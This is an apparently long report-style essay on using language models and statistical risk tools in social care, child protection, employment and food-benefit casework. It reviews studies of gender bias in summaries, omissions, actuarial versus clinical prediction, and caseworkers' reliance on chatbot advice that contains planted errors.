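Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made that comparison with real care records from a London local authority. The test uses counterfactual fairness, which defines a model as fair to a person if the probability of each possible output would be the same had only their gender been different. Researchers designed this definition for outputs such as insurance premiums, which are easier to compare than summaries. Language models are also partly random and can summarise the same text differently on two occasions, so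 a difference between one pair of summaries proves little, and the test needs hundreds of pairs.

The records were descriptions of older people's needs that social workers had written for care assessments between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used a language model to make a copy of each with the gender reversed, so that Mrs Smith, an 87-year-old woman, became Mr Smith, an 87-year-old man with the same flat and difficulty walking. A program discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. Rickman also excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the gender would alter the situation itself. This left 617 people, with an average age of 82.5.

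Four models summarised both versions of every record at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6). Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were released in 2024. The other two, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Because each pair of records contained the same information, a consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model.

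Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. BART and T5 showed some differences. Gemma showed the most, and its summaries gave less emphasis to women's needs. It used about 5 percent more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8 percent more about mental health. The word "disabled" appeared 19 times, 18 of them about men. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

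In one pair of summaries, the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the same person, presented as a woman, was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which became "health complications" in the woman's version.

Gemma did this mainly by leaving out information and changing the tone. To check whether it was inventing illnesses for men, Rickman searched the original records and the summaries for 54 medical terms, and counted a term as invented if it appeared in a summary but not in the original record. The four models together invented a diagnosis only 18 times, 11 of them for women.

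No caseworker used these summaries, so the study doesn't show that women would have received less care. The worry is reasonable, though, because councils allocate care by need and a manager may use a summary alone to decide which new case is most urgent. A later visit could correct a misleading impression, but the person would have waited longer for it.

Gemma and Llama 3 were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), and much more capable models have since replaced them. Rickman's figures are therefore not estimates for a product on sale in 2026. But the two models were similar in size and age and gave opposite results, so an agency can't assume its model is fair because another passed. Rickman published the code, so an agency could rerun the test each time its supplier changes the model.

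### Finding the notes that matter to a goal

Rickman's records were no longer than 500 words. A child protection file can contain hundreds of notes, and a useful summary must pick out the ones relevant to the decision. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested this with a large Canadian child welfare agency, which was concerned that some families' cases stayed open too long.

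The agency draws up a service plan for most families, with broad objectives and specific activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. Workers then write case notes about every call, visit and email. The researchers took 100 cases with 6,031 notes and gave Llama 3.1, another small model, each note together with an activity from the family's plan. They asked it to summarise the note, then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on the activity. They chose Llama 3.1 because it could run on local computers without sending confidential records elsewhere.

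A researcher labelled the same notes by hand. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much the two sets of labels agree beyond chance. For the shortest cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80.4 percent of labels. Chance alone would have produced about 50.5 percent agreement, so kappa is (80.4 − 50.5) / (100 − 50.5) = 0.60.

| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
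|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model missed about the same share of relevant notes regardless of case length, but it marked many more irrelevant notes as relevant in longer cases. Note length does not explain this change, because individual notes were not much longer in those cases.

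Some of the errors had technical causes. If an activity mentioned a safety plan, the model accepted almost any note about safety. The researchers had removed names for privacy, so the model could not identify which parent had done something. It missed a note about a mother in hospital because it did not connect the hospital's acronym and "Form 1" with mental health treatment. A stronger model given names and a glossary might avoid many of these mistakes.

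The model also made errors in long cases, where new problems took priority over the original plan. For example, a parent whose goal was to communicate better with a child might be placed under house arrest and unable to visit, and the notes would then be about court dates and custody. The model often counted these notes as progress on the original goal.

The right answer was sometimes unclear even to people. One plan called for separated parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker ended up reluctantly mediating between them. Agency staff on the research team thought frontline workers might count this as work on the goal but managers might not. In another case, a mother cancelled several visits with her child. The first few cancellations looked harmless, and it became clear only later that she was not meeting her goal, so no model could have learned this from the first note alone.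 The study does not measure how often two people would have chosen the same label, so some of the model's apparent errors may be legitimate disagreements.

The model seemed better at tracing broad themes. Given a list that included health, custody and conflict, it marked which ones appeared in each note. The researchers plotted the results over time and saw long cases depart from their plans as health and legal problems became more prominent. The evidence that the model traced themes accurately is weaker, because they only spot-checked the labels and gave no accuracy figure. Still, a chart like this could prompt a worker to revise an outdated plan, and a few wrong labels would do little harm.

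### Why omissions are hard to catch

Omissions are harder for a reader to find than invented facts, because an omission leaves no sentence to check against the source. The reader has to go back to the whole file and decide what the summary should have included, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

Automated checkers have the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox's team took accurate medical notes, made copies with a single error, and asked language models to score each pair. The eight versions of the checker gave the flawed copy a lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such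 methods still detected only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions.

Whether people share this weakness is less certain. Fox's team cites an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. A worker who checks a draft on the day of the visit can also compare it with what they remember, but a worker who has just taken over the case has no memory of the visit and is the most likely to rely on a summary of the file.

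Many tools link each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from. These links help with three of the four errors. In the summary of the boy's case, "clean and tidy" would have no passage to link to. A click on "The partner has now left the home" would bring up "Mother says her partner left a while ago", and the reader would see that the summary had stated the mother's account as fact. The mention of an argument would link to a real sentence about shouting. A hurried reader might take that link as confirmation, but a careful one would notice the difference.

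The summary doesn't mention the boy's quietness at school, so it has no link to that part of the file. Software could instead highlight the passages that the summary leaves out. In a long file that would be nearly everything, so the software would also need a way to rank them.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a model to find omissions in generated summaries. It learned which sentences clinicians had tended to include in their own summaries, then flagged similar sentences that a generated summary had left out. Two clinicians reviewed ten flagged sentences for each of 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. The method could be useful in casework, but it would learn from past workers' choices, so if they had habitually left out what children said, it would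 not flag that omission in a generated summary.

A longer summary is a simpler remedy, but it takes longer to check. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that longer notes omitted less but tended to contain more false statements. Even a perfect link shows only that the summary matches the file, which may itself be wrong if the worker misunderstood the neighbour.

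## Caseworkers and statistical formulas compared on the same cases

A caseworker who has read an accurate and complete file still has to judge what is likely to happen next, such as whether anyone will report the family again. A statistical formula can also predict this from the same file. Researchers have been comparing the two methods for about seventy years.

### Meehl's comparison

The American psychologist Paul Meehl described how to compare professional judgement with a statistical formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A researcher collects past cases whose outcomes are known. A professional predicts the outcomes by judgement, while a formula predicts them by combining recorded facts according to a fixed rule. The researcher then compares how often each was right. The formula has to be developed on a different set of cases, because one fitted to the test cases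 would appear more accurate than it is.

In the boy's case, the caseworker and the formula would both use the file as it stood when the teacher called to predict whether the agency would receive another report within a year. Their predictions have to be compared over many cases, and several hundred can be enough to show a difference in accuracy.

Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professional. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 136 studies in medicine, mental health and other fields. In a count that Grove and Meehl published in 1996, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the professional in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. The formula was about 10 percent more accurate on average.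 When the two are about even, the formula is still the better choice if it is cheaper.

A formula gives a fact the same weight every time, based on what happened in earlier cases. A person can notice facts that the formula has no field for. Meehl's example was a man who regularly goes to the cinema but has just broken his leg. A formula based on his habits predicts that he will go this week, but someone who knows about the broken leg would predict that he won't. Case files contain facts like this, for instance that a violent partner went to prison yesterday. But the professional also has to judge which unusual facts matter, and the tally suggests that the exceptions professionals make seldom improve their overall accuracy.

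### Two kinds of checklist in child protection

Child protection researchers have mostly compared one kind of checklist with another, which is a looser test than Meehl's. A consensus-based tool lists the characteristics that experts consider important. The worker assesses the family on each one, then judges the overall risk. An actuarial tool replaces the worker's overall judgement with a fixed scoring rule derived from the outcomes of past cases.

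OJJDP's *Preventing Delinquency Through Improved Child Protection Services* (2001), a US Justice Department bulletin, describes how the Children's Research Center built its actuarial tools. Researchers read a large sample of case files, perhaps 1,000, and noted which possible risk factors each family had. They then checked which families the agency dealt with again, and kept the factors that best divided families into three or four risk groups.

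The resulting tool fits on one page. A 1998 California version rates a family as low risk if its neglect score is 0 to 4 and its abuse score is 0 to 2. Suppose the boy's family has two earlier referrals, both for neglect, and severe money problems. The family gets 1 neglect point for the current allegation, 2 for the earlier referrals and 1 for the money problems, for a total of 4. The bruise gives an abuse score of 1. If no other item applies, the family is rated low risk.

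But the boy's file says "Domestic abuse" because that was the closest option on the form for shouting with an unknown cause. A worker who took this as established would add 2 neglect points for a mother who is a victim of domestic violence, and 1 abuse point for a history of it. The neglect score would rise to 6 and the family would become moderate risk. Applying the scoring rule consistently doesn't correct a fact that was only assumed.

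Baird (1997), in *Child Abuse and Neglect*, planned a test of Michigan's actuarial tool against consensus-based tools from Washington and California. *Relative Validity of Actuarial--and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems* (Baird and Wagner, 2000) reported the results, using samples of 929 families for the actuarial tool and 908 and 876 for the other two. Baird and Wagner mainly tested whether each tool's risk groups differed in how often the agency later recorded maltreatment, and they concluded that the actuarial tool was more accurate. They were not neutral, because they had also published the research behind Michigan's original tool. A later review, *Risk and safety assessment in child welfare* (D’Andrade, Austin and Benton, 2008), reached the same conclusion, but from a small number of studies that used different definitions and measures.

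Newer studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child who later came to harm than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge (2017), in *Predicting child maltreatment*, pooled 30 studies of 87,329 people and found an average AUC of 0.681, so the tools ranked about 68 in 100 pairs correctly. Actuarial tools did better than those that relied on workers' judgement.

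Zhu, Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, pooled 28 studies with 136,700 participants and found almost the same average, 0.686. But they treated structured judgement as a separate type of tool, one that gives the worker defined items, many drawn from research, and leaves the final rating to the worker.

| Type of tool | What produces the final rating | Results pooled | AUC |
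|---|---|---|---|
| Structured judgement | The worker, using items drawn from research | 13 | 0.751 |
| Actuarial | A fixed scoring rule | 44 | 0.662 |
| Consensus-based | The worker, using experts' list of factors | 8 | 0.580 |

Structured judgement did significantly better than the other types. The gap between actuarial and consensus-based tools, which Baird and Wagner had thought decisive, could have been due to chance.

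This ranking would mean that workers add something a scoring rule leaves out, but the tools were mostly tested on different families in different countries, and some groups of families are easier to rank than others. The classification is also open to dispute, because the largest structured-judgement sample, of 15,100 families, comes from a Minnesota tool that the state's own *2017 Supplemental Item Report* describes as actuarial. I put little weight on the order of the three types and more on the average, which is about 0.68 in both meta-analyses. A tool at that level is useful for sorting many families, but it will often be wrong about a particular child.

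### The English models that missed their target

Machine learning models can use many more facts than a one-page checklist, including the text of case notes. What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, tested such models on past records from four local authorities in *Machine learning in children's services: does it work?* (2020). The researchers set the threshold for success in advance at an average precision of 65 percent. Precision is the share of flagged children who go on to have the predicted outcome, and average precision combines that share across different cutoffs.

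None of the models reached the target. On average, they missed four out of five children at risk, and about six in ten of the children they flagged were not at risk.

These figures look much worse than an AUC of 0.68, but AUC measures something different. Imagine 1,000 children, of whom 50 will come to serious harm. A model flags 25 children, and 10 of them are among the 50. It misses 80 percent of the children who will come to serious harm, and 60 percent of its flags are wrong. Yet a flagged child is eight times as likely to come to serious harm as the average child (40 percent against 5 percent), so the model's predictions are better than chance. An agency could use the model to decide whom to visit first, but using it as an alarm would be dangerous, because a social worker might be reassured by the absence of a flag.

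The trial judged the models against a fixed threshold rather than against social workers' predictions, so it can't show that social workers would have done better. It is still strong evidence against assuming that a model will be accurate enough just because formulas usually predict better than people in Meehl's comparison.

### Who finds work within six months

Employment services offer a closer match to Meehl's design. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compares three forecasts for the same 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany. Caseworkers recorded whether they expected each person to find a job within six months, usually after a first meeting that averaged about 50 minutes. The jobseekers estimated their own chances as a percentage. The third forecast came from a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It was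 trained on the records of people who became unemployed in the same five regions a year earlier.

The jobseekers were optimistic: about 48 percent were completely certain that they would find work in time, and only about 9 percent put their chances below half. Each of the three forecasts still added information that the other two lacked. Jobseekers and caseworkers sometimes knew things that the model had not captured, although van den Berg and colleagues (2024) add in a later version of the paper that this was less true of the caseworkers.

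The design put the caseworkers at a disadvantage. They could answer only yes or no, so a person with a 55 percent chance and a person with a 95 percent chance both counted as "yes". The jobseekers were interviewed four to six weeks into unemployment, by which time some may have had a promising job interview. A caseworker can also make a correct forecast look wrong by acting on it. If she expects a man to struggle and sends him on a course that helps him find a job, her prediction counts as wrong.

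Van den Berg and colleagues suggest either feeding people's assessments into the model or showing the model's prediction to the caseworker. Their study supports the first idea more directly, because it tested forecasts combined by calculation. It doesn't show whether a caseworker can combine them as well in her head.

### Learning what agencies do

Social security records show when someone starts a new job, but harm to a child often leaves no record, so developers train their models on a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for the harm. The Children's Research Center used families' "reinvolvement" with the agency, which generally meant new referrals, confirmed maltreatment, injuries or placements away from home. Most of these depend on somebody reporting the family or the agency taking action. The Colorado score predicts only removal into foster care.

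Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 children, and 100 in each come to serious harm. The agency watches the first neighbourhood more closely and removes 60 children there, against 30 in the second. A model trained to predict removal will predict twice the risk for children in the first neighbourhood (6 percent against 3 percent), although children in both are equally likely to come to serious harm. If the agency then uses the score to decide whom to investigate, it will watch the first neighbourhood even more closely, find more to act on, and produce records that seem to confirm the score.

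Testing the model on later removals won't expose the problem, because the agency does remove more children from the first neighbourhood. A test in the OJJDP bulletin has this weakness. California agencies used a decision tree to mark some reports as needing an immediate response. Over six months, 13 percent of those cases ended in removal, compared with 3.2 percent of lower-priority cases. OJJDP calls this strong support for the tool. It may be, but the urgent label also meant that workers visited sooner and had reason to expect danger, either of which could have made removal more likely.

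Using later injuries as the outcome creates the opposite problem, because once an agency has removed a child, nobody can observe whether the child would have been hurt at home. The most dangerous families may then have few later injuries on record, and a model could associate their characteristics with low risk.

Proxies matter most when agencies have treated groups differently. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* (Jenkins and Tilbury, 2024) examined the tool used in Queensland, Australia. Most of the tool's items predicted a family's race better than they predicted a return to child protection, and the tool wrongly rated many Indigenous children as high risk. Practitioners could depart from its rating, but their discretion did not reduce the bias.

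Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits, which avoids part of this problem in evaluating the Colorado score but doesn't change what its developers trained it to predict.

### Reviewing food benefit cases

Payment errors are easier to define than harm. For SNAP, state auditors take a random sample of cases each month, interview the households again and work out what each should have received. They enter the results in a structured record that shows where each error occurred (in wages, for example) and what caused it (such as a typing mistake).

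From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6 percent or more will have to pay part of its benefit costs. The rate counts money overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits. States therefore want experienced staff to check cases before payment, but they can't check everything. In November 2026, Chohlas-Wood, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways of choosing what to check:

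- Risk scores rank the cases, and reviewers search the likeliest ones for errors in chosen categories, such as earned income.
- An AI system compares the documents in every case with what the caseworker entered, and reviewers check only the discrepancies it flags.
- Reviewers check the AI flags first, in order of the cases' risk scores, then search cases that have no flags.

The risk model was real, trained on audits for 2022 and 2023 and used to rank cases from 2024, but the AI was simulated. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had found, assumed which types a language model could detect in the documents, and flagged 80 percent of those. False flags made up a fifth of the total. The simulated system could catch wages copied wrongly from a payslip, but not a job that the applicant never mentioned.

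Of the 27 states (counting Washington, DC) that started with error rates at or above 6 percent, the combined method brought 26 below that level, risk scores alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. California fell below 6 percent quickly with flags alone, but Massachusetts was still at or above it after reviewers had found all the errors the AI could detect. In the median state where both risk scores alone and the combined method succeeded, risk scores alone took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

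Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions about reviewers. Checking a flag takes five minutes and fixes a real error 80 percent of the time. In an hour, a reviewer checks 12 flags, of which 9.6 are real, and fixes about 7.7 errors. Searching a category takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so a reviewer can fix at most three categories an hour, even if every one contains an error. Flags would therefore lead to more than twice as many fixes per hour, however good the risk score was. This explains why risk-based review still cost three times as much when Chohlas-Wood assumed perfect knowledge of which cases contained errors.

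Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Cost of risk scores alone, as a multiple of the combined method |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 |
| Category search takes 5 minutes | 3.5 |
| Category search takes 20 minutes | 14.0 |
| Category search succeeds 80% of the time | 2.8 |
| Flag check takes 10 minutes | 4.2 |

The combined method stayed ahead throughout, but real searches may be faster than any of those simulated. In one state that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced staff checked earned and unearned income together in less than five minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the main simulation. Nobody knows how long a real flag would take to resolve. The costs also leave out building the AI system, and the public data exclude households that should have received nothing, which lowers most states' starting error rates and makes the target easier to reach.

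The simulation is a good reason for states to run a pilot, but it doesn't show how many errors a current language model would find, or whether extra checks would delay payments to people who need food.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that most research on these tools tests the algorithm by itself. A child protection agency has to decide whether an allegation meets the legal definition of abuse or neglect, whether the harm is likely to happen again, and whether its involvement would help. A risk score estimates only the likelihood of a future event. In the earlier example, the team that screened out the family scoring 19 applied the law correctly, even though its decision might count as an error in a comparison of predictions.

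Who should get limited help also depends on how much difference it would make to them. Suppose one jobseeker has a 10 percent chance of finding work with or without a training course, while another's chance would rise from 50 to 70 percent. An accurate model would rank the first as more likely to stay unemployed, but the second should get the place on the course. To know whom the course would help, an agency needs evidence of its effect, which records of who found work don't provide by themselves.

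Even a yes-or-no prediction requires choosing which mistakes to accept. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between doctors and formulas largely to where each sets the cutoff for a positive diagnosis. A hotline team that investigates more families will catch more harm and disturb more innocent parents. A formula with a higher cutoff will do the reverse, and accuracy alone doesn't settle which an agency should prefer.

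In all these comparisons, the person and the formula worked separately. Caseworkers in the German study did not see the random forest's predictions, and no reviewer handled the simulated flags. Once workers see a score, they may rely on it too much or too little, so an agency that buys the more accurate predictor could end up with decisions no better than before.

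## Experiments that vary the quality of the advice

Researchers can test how caseworkers respond to advice that may be wrong by planting errors in it. This requires questions with known answers, which are easier to find in food benefits than in child protection.

### A chatbot with planted errors

In 2025, Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from more than 30 non-profits in California. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and a third had taken part in a Los Angeles pilot of Nava's chatbot. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

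Each question gives the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability and employment status, then describes a problem. For example, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A disabled 65-year-old can do this, but a 40-year-old with no disability cannot. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that auditors had found in real cases, so the test was meant to be hard. Guessing would score 20 to 25 percent.

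The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without advice. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had written the suggestions in advance, and SNAP experts and the research team had chosen the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, for 35 questions, the most plausible wrong one. The researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53 percent (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100 percent by choosing which version to show.

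| Advice | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of advice | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low accuracy (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium accuracy (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High accuracy (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The averages in the third column are calculated from the number of caseworkers at each accuracy level. All three groups with advice did better than the caseworkers without it, even when the chatbot was often wrong. But all three scored lower than the advice they were given, so none achieved complementarity. Caseworkers in the high-accuracy group would have done much better by copying every suggestion.

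The advice did not save time. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with it and 38 without.

### What wrong advice does to an easy question

The group scores mix the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. To separate the two, Gosciak and colleagues looked only at the 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion available. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard by how well the caseworkers without advice had done on it.

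| Questions | No advice | After right advice | After wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

On easy questions, wrong advice cut accuracy from 75 to 30 percent, a fall of three-fifths, or nearly two-thirds in the researchers' analysis of all the questions. This is clear overreliance, because most of these caseworkers would have answered correctly without advice. Wrong advice did less damage on hard questions because caseworkers without advice scored about what they would have by guessing, which left little accuracy to lose.

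Right advice had the opposite pattern. It added only 10 points on easy questions but 45 on hard ones.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates at the end of how accurate the advice had been showed almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They also did not agree with the good chatbots significantly more often than with the bad ones. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept a suggestion was how often she had accepted earlier ones. Years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

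### Why better advice stopped helping

The advice was 24 points more accurate in the medium-accuracy group than in the low-accuracy group, and the caseworkers were 16 points more accurate. In the high-accuracy group, the advice was another 11 points more accurate, but the caseworkers improved by only 3. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau".

When every suggestion is right, a caseworker's score equals the share of suggestions she agrees with. The 19 caseworkers who had a perfect chatbot answered 65 percent of hard questions correctly, compared with 22 percent for caseworkers without advice. They therefore rejected about a third of the correct suggestions, on questions where their own knowledge was little better than a guess.

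The caseworkers' accuracy clearly fell further below the chatbot's as the chatbot improved, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. The researchers also fitted a straight line, in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds about 0.57 points to the caseworkers' accuracy. That line predicts 71 percent for the medium group and 77 percent for the high group, close to the actual 73 and 76. With only 17 caseworkers in the medium group, some of the flattening may be due to chance.

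Gosciak and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of trust, which fits the caseworkers' inability to judge the chatbot's quality. Inattention can't explain much of the gap. Although 37 percent of participants failed a check in the middle of the test that told them to choose a particular wrong answer, those who passed scored 77 percent with high-accuracy advice, almost the same as the whole group.

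If caseworkers trusted the tool more, they would follow more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct suggestions. Warnings about a chatbot's limits can put people off correct answers. Caseworkers need a way to tell which suggestions to doubt. Unlike the suggestions in the experiment, Nava's real chatbot shows passages from the policy documents, and a caseworker with time to read them could catch some errors. Earlier research found that citations increase people's trust in an answer. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

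### How accurate a tool has to be

The experiment provides what is needed to work out when a tool does more good than harm. Let *b* be a caseworker's accuracy without advice, *c* her accuracy after right advice, and *w* her accuracy after wrong advice. If the advice is right with probability *q*, her expected accuracy with the tool is

*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

The tool helps if this is greater than *b*. Subtracting *w* from both sides gives *q* × (*c* − *w*) > *b* − *w*. As long as *c* is greater than *w*, the tool therefore helps when

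*q* > (*b* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

For easy questions, the break-even point is (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7) = 45.3 / 55.7, or 81 percent. For hard questions, it is (22.4 − 13.2) / (67.7 − 13.2) = 9.2 / 54.5, or 17 percent. These inputs come from the experiment. The same calculation gives 56 percent for medium questions.

If a chatbot were right 80 percent of the time on every kind of question, caseworkers using it would score 0.8 × 85.4 + 0.2 × 29.7 = 74.3 percent on easy questions, slightly worse than without it. On hard questions, they would score 0.8 × 67.7 + 0.2 × 13.2 = 56.8 percent, two and a half times their score without it. An agency that looked only at the average would see a large improvement and miss the small loss on easy questions.

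The rule also shows how much the caseworkers' own judgement contributed. Someone who copies every suggestion has *c* = 100 and *w* = 0, so her break-even point is *b*. On easy questions that would be 75 percent, below the actual 81. By choosing which suggestions to follow, the caseworkers needed a more accurate chatbot than if they had followed them all. Someone who could spot and ignore every wrong suggestion would have *w* = *b*, and any chatbot that was sometimes right would help her.

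The 81 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on only four questions, and on average only about 16 caseworkers without advice answered each question in the study. The researchers also used those same answers to sort the questions by difficulty, so some may have counted as easy partly because the few people who saw them were lucky. If the true unaided accuracy were 70 percent instead of 75, the break-even point would fall to 72 percent. The same problem probably makes the figure for hard questions too low. The difference between easy and hard questions would still be large after any plausible correction.

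An agency also has to measure *q* separately for each kind of question, because a chatbot's mistakes do less harm if they fall mostly on questions that caseworkers would get wrong anyway. The experiment provides slight evidence of this pattern, since 20 of the 35 questions with a plausible wrong suggestion were hard and only four were easy.

Finally, the rule treats all mistakes as equal. If a caseworker wrongly encourages the boy's mother to apply for food assistance, the agency turns her down and she loses some time. If the caseworker wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and nobody will discover the error. An agency could reasonably require a higher *q* for advice that discourages people from applying.

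### From the test to an office

In everyday work, caseworkers have to type their own questions and get answers in prose. When the researchers gave 89 of the test questions to Nava's chatbot, it answered 85 percent correctly in multiple-choice form and 76 percent without the answer options. The experts had also picked the best available suggestions for the experiment, so the benefits of correct advice may be smaller in practice.

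The ban on looking things up also affects the break-even point. About 45 percent of the participants use Google more than once a day at work, and many also consult colleagues or policy manuals. Without a chatbot, they would realistically search for the answer, and they would probably get more than 49 percent of these questions right. A higher *b* raises the break-even point. But a caseworker who can look things up can also check a suspicious suggestion, which raises *w* and lowers the break-even point. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

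Current models are better than the two that wrote the suggestions, but their accuracy on benefit questions is still limited. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on SNAP questions from across the United States and lets them search the web and ask the client for more details. In October 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, met 76.9 percent of the criteria that SNAP experts had set for a good answer, compared with 68.1 percent for the best model in the original study, published in June. This score is not the *q* in the rule, because each question has about seven criteria, and an answer can be right about eligibility but omit a deadline, or get most of the details right and the main point wrong.

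Vals AI also found that models did badly when the answer depended on how a particular local office works, such as how it reschedules a missed interview. An experienced local caseworker may well know this. A caseworker with a chatbot therefore has the best chance of beating both the chatbot and an unaided colleague on questions of this kind.

### Officials who follow advice they already agree with

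The caseworkers in the SNAP experiment were easily swayed, but officials with firmer opinions may not be. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) presented 124 Dutch police officers with three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose where to go to help close off the area. A mock AI system predicted the offender's escape routes and recommended a location. The researchers varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' professional intuition and whether the system explained it.

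Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched what they already thought, and were less inclined to trust those that didn't. Explanations made no difference to their trust, although the researchers had designed them to be simple and to compare the recommended location with the alternative.

This looks like the opposite of what happened with the caseworkers, who abandoned answers they would probably have got right. The most likely reason is that the police officers were more confident in their own judgement. They have training and street experience in choosing locations, while only 4 percent of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material in the test. The studies also measured different things. Selten and colleagues recorded trust and agreement, so their results don't show whether officers were right to resist the system.

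Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits an existing belief, and it is most worrying when that belief is a prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), whose work Selten and colleagues build on, asked participants to judge teachers after reading a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not defer to an algorithm's prediction more than to a human expert's. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

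This pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to pursue parents who claimed childcare benefits. In the SNAP experiment, changing the client's age or gender also made no significant difference when the correct answer stayed the same. The evidence that officials follow advice when it fits their stereotypes is therefore weaker than the evidence that they follow it when it fits their professional judgement.

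An agency should check whether its staff respond differently to the same score for minority and majority families, because a fair tool can't prevent this. In an invented example, 100 minority families and 100 majority families all have the same high risk score and are in equal danger. If the screening team acts on the score for 90 of the minority families and 70 of the majority families, it will investigate minority families more often, although both groups had the same score. Any agency that records its overrides could calculate the real numbers, which an audit of the score alone would not reveal.

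### Whether a person and a tool can beat both

The caseworkers did better with advice than without it, but worse than the advice alone, which is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually regard as small.

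Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creating content, such as writing text. MIT Sloan reports that one of the researchers said many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

In the SNAP experiment, even the worst chatbot was about as accurate as the average unaided caseworker, so the shortfall is what we would expect from the meta-analysis. But if the law requires a person to decide, the agency needs to know whether the tool improves that person's decisions, rather than how the two together compare with the better of them alone. By that standard, Vaccaro and colleagues' results are encouraging. However, most of their experiments predate the current generation of language models, and many of the tasks are unlike casework, so the size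 of the benefit may not carry over.

Later research suggests that how people and AI combine their answers matters. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of both people and AI models were more accurate than either alone. The study used more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic medical cases. People and models made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

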